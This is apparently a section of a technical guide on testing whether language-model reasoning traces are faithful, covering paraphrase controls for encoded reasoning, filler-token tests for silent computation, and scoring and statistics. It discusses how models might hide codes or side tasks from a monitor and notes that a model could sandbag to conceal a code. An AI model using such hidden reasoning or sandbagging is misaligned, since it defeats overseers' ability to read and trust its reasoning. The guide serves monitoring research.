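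The task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the letters in some traces but left the digits alone. When they asked for the answers, the gap was close to zero because the digits were enough. When they asked whether a trace contained a remark about being tested, the gap rose sharply as they enciphered more of the words. A tester who checked only the answers would have concluded that these traces were readable. It is therefore safer to ask several questions about the same trace, including some about the behaviour a monitor would look for.

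In practice, testers can't measure the best score a model could reach, so they estimate it by prompting. The gap will look too large if they prompt the comparison model poorly, and too small if they prompt the tested model poorly. A model that recognized the test could also hide a code by deliberately answering badly. And if it saved hidden information for later, a test that ended before then would not detect it.

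### Controls for a paraphrase test

With only one paraphraser, a tester can't tell whether a result comes from the trace or from that paraphraser's habits, so it is better to use several, from different developers and with instructions ranging from light to aggressive. If accuracy falls more when the paraphrases contain more factual errors, lost content is the likely cause. If it falls equally far when the facts are intact, a code becomes more plausible. At least one paraphraser should come from a different family than the tested model, because related models may partly understand each other's codes and a related paraphraser might keep the code as part of the meaning.

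To check the content, a program can first compare every number and unit in the original with those in the paraphrase. This would catch the change from annual to monthly expenses. A language model can then check that the paraphrase keeps every step, and a person should read a sample, including some that the model passed. If the paraphraser damages 16% of the traces, and each damaged trace turns a correct answer into a wrong one, accuracy will fall by 16 points even when no trace contains a code. The tester should therefore discard the damaged pairs and recalculate accuracy for both versions of the remaining traces.

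The most useful control is a second model that answers from both the original and the paraphrase. It should be a model that fails these questions without a trace, since otherwise its success would say nothing about the text. When the tested model does worse after the paraphrase, the second model's results help to explain why:

| Second model with the original | Second model with the paraphrase | Likely reason for the tested model's drop |
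|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The paraphrase lost content |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The new wording disrupted the tested model, or it used a code alongside readable reasoning |
| Fails | Fails | The original contains a code, or the second model is too weak to follow it |

To choose between the explanations in the second row, the tester can paraphrase traces known to be readable, such as solutions written by people, and see whether the tested model also does worse with the paraphrased versions. If it does, the new wording is probably the cause. For the third row, the tester can try a more capable second model. If that model succeeds with the original trace, it has either followed reasoning that the weaker model couldn't or deciphered the code. Its explanation of the trace may show which.

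The table doesn't help when paraphrasing leaves the tested model's accuracy unchanged. The tester then needs evidence that the paraphraser can remove codes. For example, the tester can plant a known code in similar traces and check whether it survives, or use a model trained to encode its reasoning. If the paraphraser removes several formatting and wording codes without losing content, an unchanged score on the real traces is good evidence against codes of those kinds. To look for codes in the meaning, the tester still has to measure the gap, using questions about whatever the model might be hiding.

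## Replace the reasoning with filler to look for silent computation

Replacing a trace with filler can show whether the model needs the trace's meaning, which a paraphrase can't show because it keeps that meaning. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes two rival accounts of why written reasoning improves answers. The model may use the facts and intermediate results in the text, or it may just use the extra computation. Filler removes the facts and intermediate results but keeps the extra computation.

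### How a row of dots can help

Suppose a model gets the question 17 × 24 followed by thirty dots, and silently computes the two partial products, 340 and 68, at different dots. According to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, the forward pass that produces the answer can look up what the network computed at the dots, so it can add the two products.

A language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so filler should help only if it comes after the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this by having Claude Opus 4.5 multiply four-digit numbers without showing its working. It got 71.8% right with no filler, 73.4% with the word "pause" repeated before the question, and 80.7% with the same filler after the question.

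Each filler dot adds parallel computation but passes on no written result, so filler can't take a model past the limit that He and colleagues defined.

### Run the test

1. Choose questions that pass the selection rule.
2. Put filler where the trace was, with about as many tokens.
3. Prefill the start of the answer, as in the removal test.
4. Ask the same questions with no trace and with the original trace, and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
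5. Compare the three accuracies.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes nearly the same comparison for each question and adds two conditions: a correct trace that the tester supplies and a trace with one small error.

The tester also has to choose the filler.

| Filler | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | No content at all | A long row of dots is unusual text and may disrupt the model |
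| Counting (1 2 3 …) | Gave Opus 4.5 its largest gains | Does nothing for some models that other filler helps |
| The question again | Helps some models that counting doesn't | Gives the model a second reading of the question |
| Reasoning about another problem | Looks like a normal trace | The model may copy a number from it |

For some models the choice of filler hardly matters. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems. It solved 45% with no filler, 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300, 50% with dots, and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin placeholder text. Repeating the problem five times also brought it to 51%. But Qwen3-235B improved from 31.6% to 35.8% with the repeated problem and only to 32.7% with counting, a gain that could be due to chance.

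A repeated question isn't strictly filler, because the repetition lets the network process every word with access to the whole question. On the first pass, it processes the opening words without access to the ending. A model might do better for this reason, so a tester who repeats the question should also try dots or counting.

Reasoning about another problem should disturb the model less than 300 dots would, though Baherwani and colleagues didn't test ordinary reasoning text as filler. As in the removal test, it is safest to cut the text off before it states an answer.

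One of their experiments does show how such text can mislead a tester. They trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of school word problems. The model wrote a trace for each problem, and the training penalized anything in the first trace that might help with the second problem. The model then solved 96.5% of the second problems. Deleting the first trace lowered this to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored all the lost accuracy. A tester who only deleted the trace might have wrongly concluded that the model was using that text as time to think. This is a good reason to run every filler test with a single token as well.

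### Length, instructions and examples

The tester should measure length in tokens, using the model's own tokenizer, because texts with the same number of words can have very different numbers of tokens. Counting from 1 to 100, for example, takes about 200 tokens.

Accuracy can fall when the filler gets too long. On arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, Opus 4.5 scored 46.8% with no filler, 56.5% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 30, 58.7% with 1 to 100 and 55.5% with 1 to 1,000. If the original trace has thousands of tokens, filler of the same length may do worse than much shorter filler, so it makes sense to try several lengths and report both the best score and the score at the matched length.

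It seems to matter little whether the model knows what the filler is for. Greenblatt's usual prompt said that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem. A reader suggested that this sentence alone might improve the answers, so Greenblatt varied it for Opus 4.5:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler, with the explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
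| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The last score is close to the 45.2% the model got with neither. Baherwani and colleagues also found that removing the explanation made almost no difference to Opus 4.5.

Examples in the prompt matter much more. When Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B at one length, 13 lowered its accuracy on multiplication. With ten solved examples containing the same filler in the prompt, all 17 raised it. The examples probably make the format familiar. The runs without filler need examples too, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of the examples.

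### From no effect to a clear gain

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that strings of dots did not improve accuracy on any of their eight tasks. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this isn't a limit of the transformer design, so these models may just not have learned to use the filler. They trained a tiny transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on puzzles that suit parallel work. In one puzzle, the model gets a list of short digit strings and has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. Each dot can add a different pair of strings at the same time. The next layer can then check whether a third string completes each sum, and the answer position can check whether any dot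 found a match.

On lists of 12 strings, the model scored 100% with filler dots. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On a second puzzle, the model scored 95.1% with a written solution, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

The model learned to use the dots only when it also trained on written solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums. Half of its training data had dots, and half had these solutions. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better on the first puzzle than a model without filler. When the written solutions had steps that depended on earlier steps, as most human reasoning does, what the model learned from them didn't carry over to the dots. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

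Yet Greenblatt found that many recent models benefit from filler without being trained to use it. Opus 4.5 gained six points on competition problems, an improvement too consistent to be chance. The older GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no gain. Repeating the problem helped even Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, so the ability existed for some time before anyone noticed it.

The largest gains came on questions that chain several facts together. One example asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod, so the question takes three "hops". In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt had models answer such questions immediately, with and without the numbers from 1 to 300:

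| | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

The results for Gemini are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn its reasoning off. To suppress it, Greenblatt prefilled the answer, counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, and capped responses at 20 tokens. The model might still have reasoned without the service returning the text, but Greenblatt put the chance of a large overestimate at a bit under 10%. The failure on four-hop questions supports this low estimate, since hidden written reasoning would have helped there too.

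Filler helps with hops even though they have to happen in order and filler can't make room for a longer chain. Gemini answers 18% of the three-hop questions with no filler, so the whole chain must sometimes fit within its layers. Filler may help by giving the network more positions at which to get each lookup right.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested how general the effect is, in a study from July 2026. They gave 13 models 1,000 problems of each type, with ten examples in the prompt, and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. These are some of the results with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler:

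| | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

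The same filler can help a model with one task and not with another, as happened with DeepSeek V3.2. Changing the filler can also change the result. Counting as filler did not help Qwen3-235B, but all 17 kinds of filler helped it on a third task, which was to count the variables in a piece of code. So a tester who tries one filler on one task and finds no gain has learned little about what the model can do silently. These tasks are also becoming too easy. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of the arithmetic problems right with no trace and no filler, so filler had almost no room to improve its score.

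The study's most striking result, Claude Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic (from 61.7% to 91.7%), is probably misleading. The researchers couldn't prefill its answers, and when they asked it to count before answering, it wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time. They discarded those answers, and the few that remained probably came from easier problems. The same thing happened to a lesser degree with Opus 4.5, which scored 67% when they discarded answers with reasoning but 57% to 58% when they prevented reasoning by prefilling.

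The researchers also tested whether filler helps a model do an extra task without a monitor seeing it. They told Opus 4.5 to answer multiplication questions normally, but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. With filler, the model caught 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without it, and multiplied just as accurately on the rest. This condition was easy to check, since a product is odd only when both factors end in an odd digit. On two harder conditions, filler made no significant difference. The researchers don't claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in practice.

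### What the filler positions hold

Higher accuracy doesn't show what the network does at the dots. *Reading Between the Dots*, also from July 2026, looked inside two open-weight models while they answered four kinds of question:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
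| Add two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve equations | bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21; what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 got slightly easier equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less.

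The researchers read the models' internal states with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an intermediate state to see which token it would produce. On questions like the one about tungsten and carbon, the first atomic number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum (80) appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When a model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum didn't, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

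To test whether values present at the dots affect the answer, the researchers took the stored results at the dots of one question and inserted them while DeepSeek V3 answered a second. Both questions added the same number to a fact, but the facts differed. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On the equations, a similar swap changed 35% of the answers, but only 6% became the other question's answer. So the model uses what it computes at the dots, but it probably also gets some of its information elsewhere, such as directly from the question.

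A language model that saw only the 50 strongest tokens from the filler positions, and not the question, also recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of correctly answered examples. For the sums of two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, removing everything except numbers from the list lowered its success from 82% to 36%, because it could no longer infer the values from the names of the elements. All four tasks have intermediate values that a single word or number can express, and a plan or an intention might be much harder to recover.

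### Silent ability and normal behaviour

When filler restores the answer, the model can work it out silently, but that doesn't show that it does so when it writes its normal trace. Suppose a model can compute 17 × 24 = 408 with only thirty dots, but normally writes "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68". When it writes those steps, it may still get 408 by adding the two results from the trace.

*Reading Between the Dots* offers some evidence that computation over filler differs from written reasoning. The researchers compared DeepSeek V3's internal states on the equations with no filler, with 25 dots and with written steps. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in roughly the same order through the layers as in a single pass without filler, but were spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is a visual comparison on one task,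 but it suggests that filler makes a model do more of its usual single-pass computation rather than silently reproduce its written reasoning.

The tester therefore needs other evidence about the normal trace, such as whether the model follows a wrong step planted in it. The test is most convincing when the normal trace is irrelevant to the question, as in the model that Liu and colleagues trained to have this fault. The filler hardly differs from what that model normally writes.

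### A gain without work on the question

Filler can raise accuracy even when the model can't use it to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. On multiplication with no examples in the prompt, the model scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with the blocked filler. The blocked positions had no access to the numbers in the question, so the gain must have another cause. The researchers suggest that the extra text may change how the model distributes its attention, or may help by moving the answer to a later position.

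That is a gain of under four points in one model, and the swaps in *Reading Between the Dots* show that filler positions carry question-specific results in other cases. Still, the result makes a small gain weak evidence of silent reasoning. Few testers can block attention this way, and with a closed model only the company can. A simpler control is to put the same filler before the question. If the filler helps as much there, the model isn't using it to work on the question.

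### When filler breaks the model

A wrong answer after filler can also mislead. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right without filler. It did slightly better with the Fibonacci numbers as filler, but scored zero with the names of animals. Baherwani and colleagues found that the animal names made it abandon the short answer format and produce very long outputs. A tester who had used only animal names might have wrongly concluded that the model depended on the content of its trace.

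Something similar may have happened to Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's arithmetic test. Its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with counting as filler, but rose to 68.3% when Greenblatt repeated the problem. Counting did help it on the competition problems. In the arithmetic test, the filler may have made the model start reasoning more often, which would lower its accuracy if those responses counted as wrong, as they did in the test with hops.

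The tester can catch such failures with the same control as in the removal test, which uses questions that the model can answer without a reasoning trace. Trying at least three kinds of filler also helps, as does reading some of the raw outputs, where a long answer in the wrong format is easy to recognize.

### Compare all three accuracies

A gain over no trace is often statistically clear and still tiny next to what the original trace provides. So the tester needs all three accuracies, and can then work out how much of the trace's benefit the filler recovers:

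share recovered = (accuracy with filler − accuracy with no trace) / (accuracy with trace − accuracy with no trace)

| | No trace | Filler | Written reasoning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with special training, second puzzle (Pfau and colleagues) | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition problems (Greenblatt) | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% | 13% |

Filler improves the small transformer's accuracy nearly as much as the written solution does. With filler, Opus 4.5 still scores almost 40 points lower than it does with written reasoning. Both results are evidence of silent computation, but only the small transformer's resembles the internalized signature. Greenblatt doesn't give Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions with reasoning, but Opus 4.5 gets over 95% of them right with reasoning. If Gemini does about as well, filler provides about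 a fifth of the benefit of reasoning, even though it nearly doubles Gemini's score.

An average can hide differences between questions. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, its net gain from filler was only about three points, but counting turned 9% of its answers from wrong to right, so it must also have made some right answers wrong. A share of 13% could mean that filler is enough for one question in eight and useless for the rest, or that it helps a little with all of them. The tester can tell which by running each question many times in all three conditions. If filler raises accuracy on one question from 5% to 90% and leaves another at 5%, the model can answer the first silently but needs something in the text of its trace for the second.

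## Score the results and read them together

After the three tests, the tester has answers to each question under four conditions: the original trace, no trace, a paraphrase and filler. Researchers score these answers in three main ways, which can give conflicting results on the same data.

### Changed answers and lost accuracy

The simplest score is the share of answers that change, and Lanham and colleagues based their tests on it. It counts every change, even from one wrong answer to another, whereas lost accuracy measures only the net change in the number of correct answers.

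Suppose removing the trace changes 70 of 200 answers: 30 from right to wrong, 26 from wrong to right, and 14 from one wrong answer to another. The share of changed answers is 35%, but accuracy falls by only 2 points. The trace affects many answers without improving accuracy much, as on LogiQA. When nearly all the original answers are right, the share of changed answers and the drop in accuracy are nearly equal.

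All three tests need the comparison between two ordinary runs that the removal test used, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the gap researchers report between two models.

Both scores also depend on how a program reads the answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, scored answers once with a strict format rule and once with a looser one. People who checked answers that only the looser rule had accepted confirmed 98.1% of them as correct. A tester who uses only the strict rule may count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure of reasoning.

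### The log-probability score

Liu and colleagues score probabilities instead, which can reveal a loss of confidence too small to change the answer. They take the answer that the model gave with its trace, whether right or wrong, and compare its probability before and after the intervention. For removal and filler, the formula is:

score = (ln p_before − ln p_after) / −(ln p_before + ln p_after)

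It is easier to read with L = −ln p, which is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Replacing each ln p with −L gives:

score = (L_after − L_before) / (L_after + L_before)

The removal and paraphrase scores use opposite signs. A removal score near 1 means the answer became much less likely without the trace, and a paraphrase score near −1 means it became much less likely after rewording. A value near 0 on either score means the answer's likelihood changed little.

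If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20, L rises from 0.105 to 1.609, and the score is 1.504 / 1.715 = 0.88. If the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, L rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the score is 0.0009 / 0.0011 = 0.82. The second score is almost as high as the first, even though the model would still give the same answer 999 times in 1,000.

This happens because only the ratio of the two L values matters. If r = L_after / L_before, the score is (r − 1) / (r + 1), so any tenfold rise in L scores 0.82:

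| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 15.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 10.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 10.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.43 |

A post-hoc trace can score as necessary if it makes an already confident model very slightly more confident. Models are often this confident after reasoning. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that reads both images and text answered 200 questions over several rounds. Once its earlier reasoning and answer were in the conversation, the log-probability of its next answer was close to zero, meaning the model was nearly certain. The paper describes a weaker version of this effect after a single trace that builds towards a conclusion, even if the trace never states the answer.

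Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a similar choice of scores for experiments that swap a network's internal states. They recommend calculating several, since this takes little extra work. A count of right answers can miss a large change that almost flips the answer, and the log-probability of an answer barely changes once its probability is close to 1. When the scores disagree, they rely most on the difference between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one.

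That difference doesn't solve the problem here, though it works well for adding up the contributions of a network's parts. Measured against all other answers together, it falls by 3.6 when the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.20, and still by 2.3 when it drops from 0.9999 to 0.999. The plain fall in probability, 0.70 in the first case and 0.0009 in the second, is more useful for judging whether the answer would survive. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also measures the change in the model's prediction score, on a scale from −1 to 1, instead of counting changed answers. It cautions that all such measures are proxies, because nobody has a record of the model's real reasoning to check them against.

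A tester who measures the probability of an answer should include all of its tokens, because two different answers can begin with the same token, as 408 and 418 might if the model writes one digit at a time. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* measured confidence from the first token and had to discard traces where this happened, about 9% of all traces on average.

### Comparing with a baseline model

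A score of 0.60 is hard to interpret alone, so Liu and colleagues compare each model with a baseline. They use Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread among individual scores:

d = (average score of baseline − average score of tested model) / s

The definition doesn't specify s. The usual choice is the pooled standard deviation, which for equal numbers of questions is √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. If the baseline averages 0.80 on removal, the tested model averages 0.50 and both standard deviations are 0.20, then d = 1.5. A clearly positive d on removal suggests post-hoc reasoning, one on filler suggests internalized reasoning, and one on paraphrase suggests encoded reasoning.

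By convention, a d of 0.8 is large, but a tiny effect can produce a large d if each model's scores vary little. Suppose the baseline averages 0.00 on paraphrase, the tested model averages −0.05 and both standard deviations are 0.05. Then d = 1, although a score of −0.05 corresponds to a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.89. These numbers are realistic, since Liu and colleagues' encoded model averaged between −0.02 and −0.05 when they checked different paraphrasers. The tester should always report both averages with d.

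The value of d also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues used the model from before they trained a fault into it, and assumed that this version was healthy. If the baseline already has the fault, d will be close to zero. Training can also make a model more confident, which changes its log-probability scores even if it still uses its traces the same way.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row gives a different model's accuracies on the same 200 questions.

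| Kind of reasoning | Original trace | No trace | Paraphrase | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 92% | 18% | 90% | 20% |
| Encoded | 92% | 18% | 45% | 20% |
| Internalized | 92% | 18% | 91% | 88% |
| Post-hoc | 92% | 90% | 91% | 90% |

In the genuine row, removing the trace lowers the score by 74 points. Replacing it with filler recovers only 2 of those points, or 3%, and paraphrasing it lowers the score by 2, so the model depends on the trace's content but not its exact wording.

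The encoded model loses 47 points after paraphrase, which suggests a code if the paraphrases kept the content. It still does much better than it does with no trace, perhaps because the paraphraser missed part of the code or because some of the reasoning is in plain language.

Filler recovers 70 of the internalized model's 74 points, or 95%, so almost any text works in place of its trace. The post-hoc model loses only 2 points without its trace, and its other two results add little information.

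The post-hoc row can apply only if the tester chose the questions with another model. The selection rule discards any question that a model can answer without a trace, so a tester who applies it to the tested model can't find post-hoc reasoning in the questions that remain. The tester can instead apply the rule to an earlier version or a similar model, then give the remaining questions to the tested model. Liu and colleagues chose their tasks by their difficulty for Qwen3-4B and ran their tests on versions of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. If the tester has only one model, the share of questions discarded because the model can answer them without a trace is a result that belongs in the report.

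### Two kinds of question in one average

Suppose a fifth model's traces are genuine on 100 of the questions and post-hoc on the other 100. Its accuracies are about 92%, 54%, 90% and 55%. A model that relies on its trace to the same moderate extent on every question could have the same averages. The difference matters because a monitor can learn something from half of the fifth model's traces and perhaps very little from the rest.

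To find out, the tester can ask each question ten times without a trace and count the right answers. If all questions of one kind are equally hard, the 200 questions should divide roughly like this:

| Right answers out of ten, no trace | Half genuine, half post-hoc | All questions alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 91 questions | 23 questions |
| 4 to 7 | 16 questions | 159 questions |
| 8 to 10 | 93 questions | 18 questions |

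The mixed model's results form two groups. If the tester calculates all four accuracies for each group on new attempts, one group should match the genuine row and the other the post-hoc row.

Real results may often fall into two groups. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* cut gpt-oss-20b's traces after each sentence and rescaled the model's confidence so that 0 was its level with no trace and 1 its level with the full trace. Most values were close to 0 or 1. The largest jump in a trace was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The researchers kept only traces that raised confidence by at least 0.5, so this doesn't show how common such traces are. But it suggests that an average of 0.5 can come from many scores near 0 and many near 1.

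A fault is harder to detect when it affects only a few questions. If a model encodes its reasoning on 20 of the 200 questions and reasons genuinely on the rest, its accuracy after paraphrase is 85.5% instead of 90%. The tester might attribute the drop to a few bad paraphrases. The tester can sort the questions by topic or length to see whether the failures cluster, and repeat the paraphrase test on the affected questions to see whether they fail consistently.

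The no-trace condition can also be a mixture if some replies contain reasoning. Nothing prevented this in 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined. Ariel and colleagues tested two ways of getting answers without a trace. In the first, they asked the model for an answer. In the second, they began the answer for it and cut it off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, gained 2.7 points from its trace when the first method supplied the no-trace answers and 16.0 when the second did.

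They also found a rough correction. If w is the share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens, then:

measured benefit of the trace ≈ (1 − w) × benefit measured with forced answers

The flagship gave long answers to 79% of these questions. The remaining 21% gives a predicted benefit of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction failed on a set of questions whose answers were often long names, because a long answer there didn't indicate reasoning.

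Suppose the genuine model in the invented example reasons in half of its "no-trace" replies. The measured loss shrinks from 74 points to about 37, so accuracy without a trace appears to be 55%. That is almost the same as for the model with half genuine and half post-hoc traces. The tester should therefore check whether some "no-trace" replies contain reasoning before trying to separate questions with genuine traces from those with post-hoc ones.

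### Separate right answers from wrong ones

It also helps to split the results by whether the original answer was right. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) studied traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful, 233 ended in a wrong answer, so a score that only detects mistakes can seem to detect unfaithfulness.

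One score deletes one step of the trace at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A faithful trace should score higher, since its steps should matter more to the answer. But when a faithful trace was compared with an unfaithful one, the faithful trace scored higher only 35% of the time. The figure was 33% among right answers and 47% among wrong answers, which is indistinguishable from chance.

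Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step, while a model that is justifying a given answer may lose track of that answer. The labels are a weakness because the annotators probably knew which answers were right. Deleting one step is also much milder than removing the whole trace, and the study didn't specifically select questions that the model needed a trace to answer. Still, the result is a good reason to report scores separately for originally right and wrong answers, and not to treat sensitivity to small deletions as a measure of honesty.

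### How many questions are enough

With n questions and an accuracy of p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions, this is about 7 points either way when accuracy is 50%, and about 4 points when it is 90%. The large differences in the worked example are far beyond these margins, but the 2-point loss after paraphrase falls within them.

This formula works badly for small question sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even if there were only a few questions. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is available in standard statistical software. For 20 right answers out of 20, the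 Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Since all four conditions use the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison because it removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. Suppose that after paraphrasing, 6 answers change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 92% to 90%. The margin of error on that difference is 5.6 points if the two conditions are treated as unrelated samples, but 2.8 points if they are paired. For paired comparisons on small sets, Bowyer and colleagues again prefer a Bayesian method.

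The paired result puts the effect of paraphrase between a gain of 0.8 points and a loss of 4.8. This limits how large the effect could be, but doesn't prove there was none. If the tester had decided beforehand to ignore losses below 5 points, the result would justify concluding that paraphrase doesn't hurt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests of this kind. Setting the threshold in advance keeps the tester from choosing one that the data happen to meet.

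If a tester runs each of 200 questions ten times, they should average the attempts for each question and calculate the margin from the 200 averages, rather than counting the attempts as 2,000 questions. Extra attempts reduce the variance only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts per question halve the variance, and unlimited attempts would cut it by two thirds. The tester should also average results across paraphrases of the same trace and across questions from the same template. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true margin was three times as large as the one calculated with the simple formula.

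To plan a test, the tester can use a simplified version of Miller's sample-size formula:

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

Here δ is the smallest loss worth detecting and v is the variance of the question-by-question differences. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If paraphrase changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions and the net loss is 5 points, then v is about 0.0975 and the test needs about 306 questions. A few dozen questions are enough to detect a loss of 40 points or more, so 200 are plenty for a fault that affects most traces but too few for a rare one.

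### When no row fits

Some results won't resemble any row of the worked example. It is better to look for the cause than to pick the nearest row. These invented examples all start from 92% accuracy with the original trace:

| No trace | Paraphrase | Filler | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 90% | 54% | Genuine on some questions and internalized on others, or filler helps a little on all | Repeat each question and look for two groups |
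| 90% | 91% | 40% | The filler disrupts the model | Use another filler and read the outputs |
| 18% | 8% | 20% | The model follows mistakes in the paraphrases | Check their content and use another paraphraser |
| 55% | 90% | 20% | The model reasons in many of its no-trace replies | Start the answer for it, or set those replies aside |

If the pattern survives these checks, the tester should repeat the test on new questions, because with many models, tasks and fillers, a few odd results will occur by chance. If the pattern appears again, it is real, and the tester should publish the four accuracies and call the case unclassified.

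### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the diagnosis and reach a different conclusion from the same numbers. The report therefore needs:

- **The model and the questions.** Give the exact model version, its sampling settings, the number and source of the questions, the selection rule, and the model used to apply it. Include the accuracies from fresh attempts and the share of questions that the rule discarded.
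- **The interventions.** Give the full prompts, the point at which the trace was cut, the paraphrasers and the fillers with their lengths in tokens. Small details matter. In Ariel and colleagues' study, rewording the request for a final answer reversed which of two models gained more from a trace in 13% of pairs on school mathematics, compared with 1% when they started the answer for the model.
- **Reasoning in the no-trace replies.** State how many contained any, and how the tester checked. Lei and colleagues found that an ordinary request to think step by step can bring visible reasoning back even with the thinking mode switched off.
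- **The results.** Give accuracy in all four conditions with margins of error, the numbers of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the number that the program couldn't read. Add the share that changed between two ordinary runs.
- **Any probability scores.** Give the plain fall in probability beside the log-probability score. For Cohen's d, name the baseline and give both averages and the standard deviation.
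- **Results for each question.** Publish them in full or show their distribution, with right and wrong original answers separate.
- **The controls and decisions.** Report the controls for format and lost content, the limits set in advance, and every filler and paraphraser tried, including those that gave awkward results.

The conclusion should name the questions it covers. For the genuine row above, the tester could conclude that the model needed the content of its traces on these 200 questions, and that the test found no sign of a code that these paraphrasers can remove.

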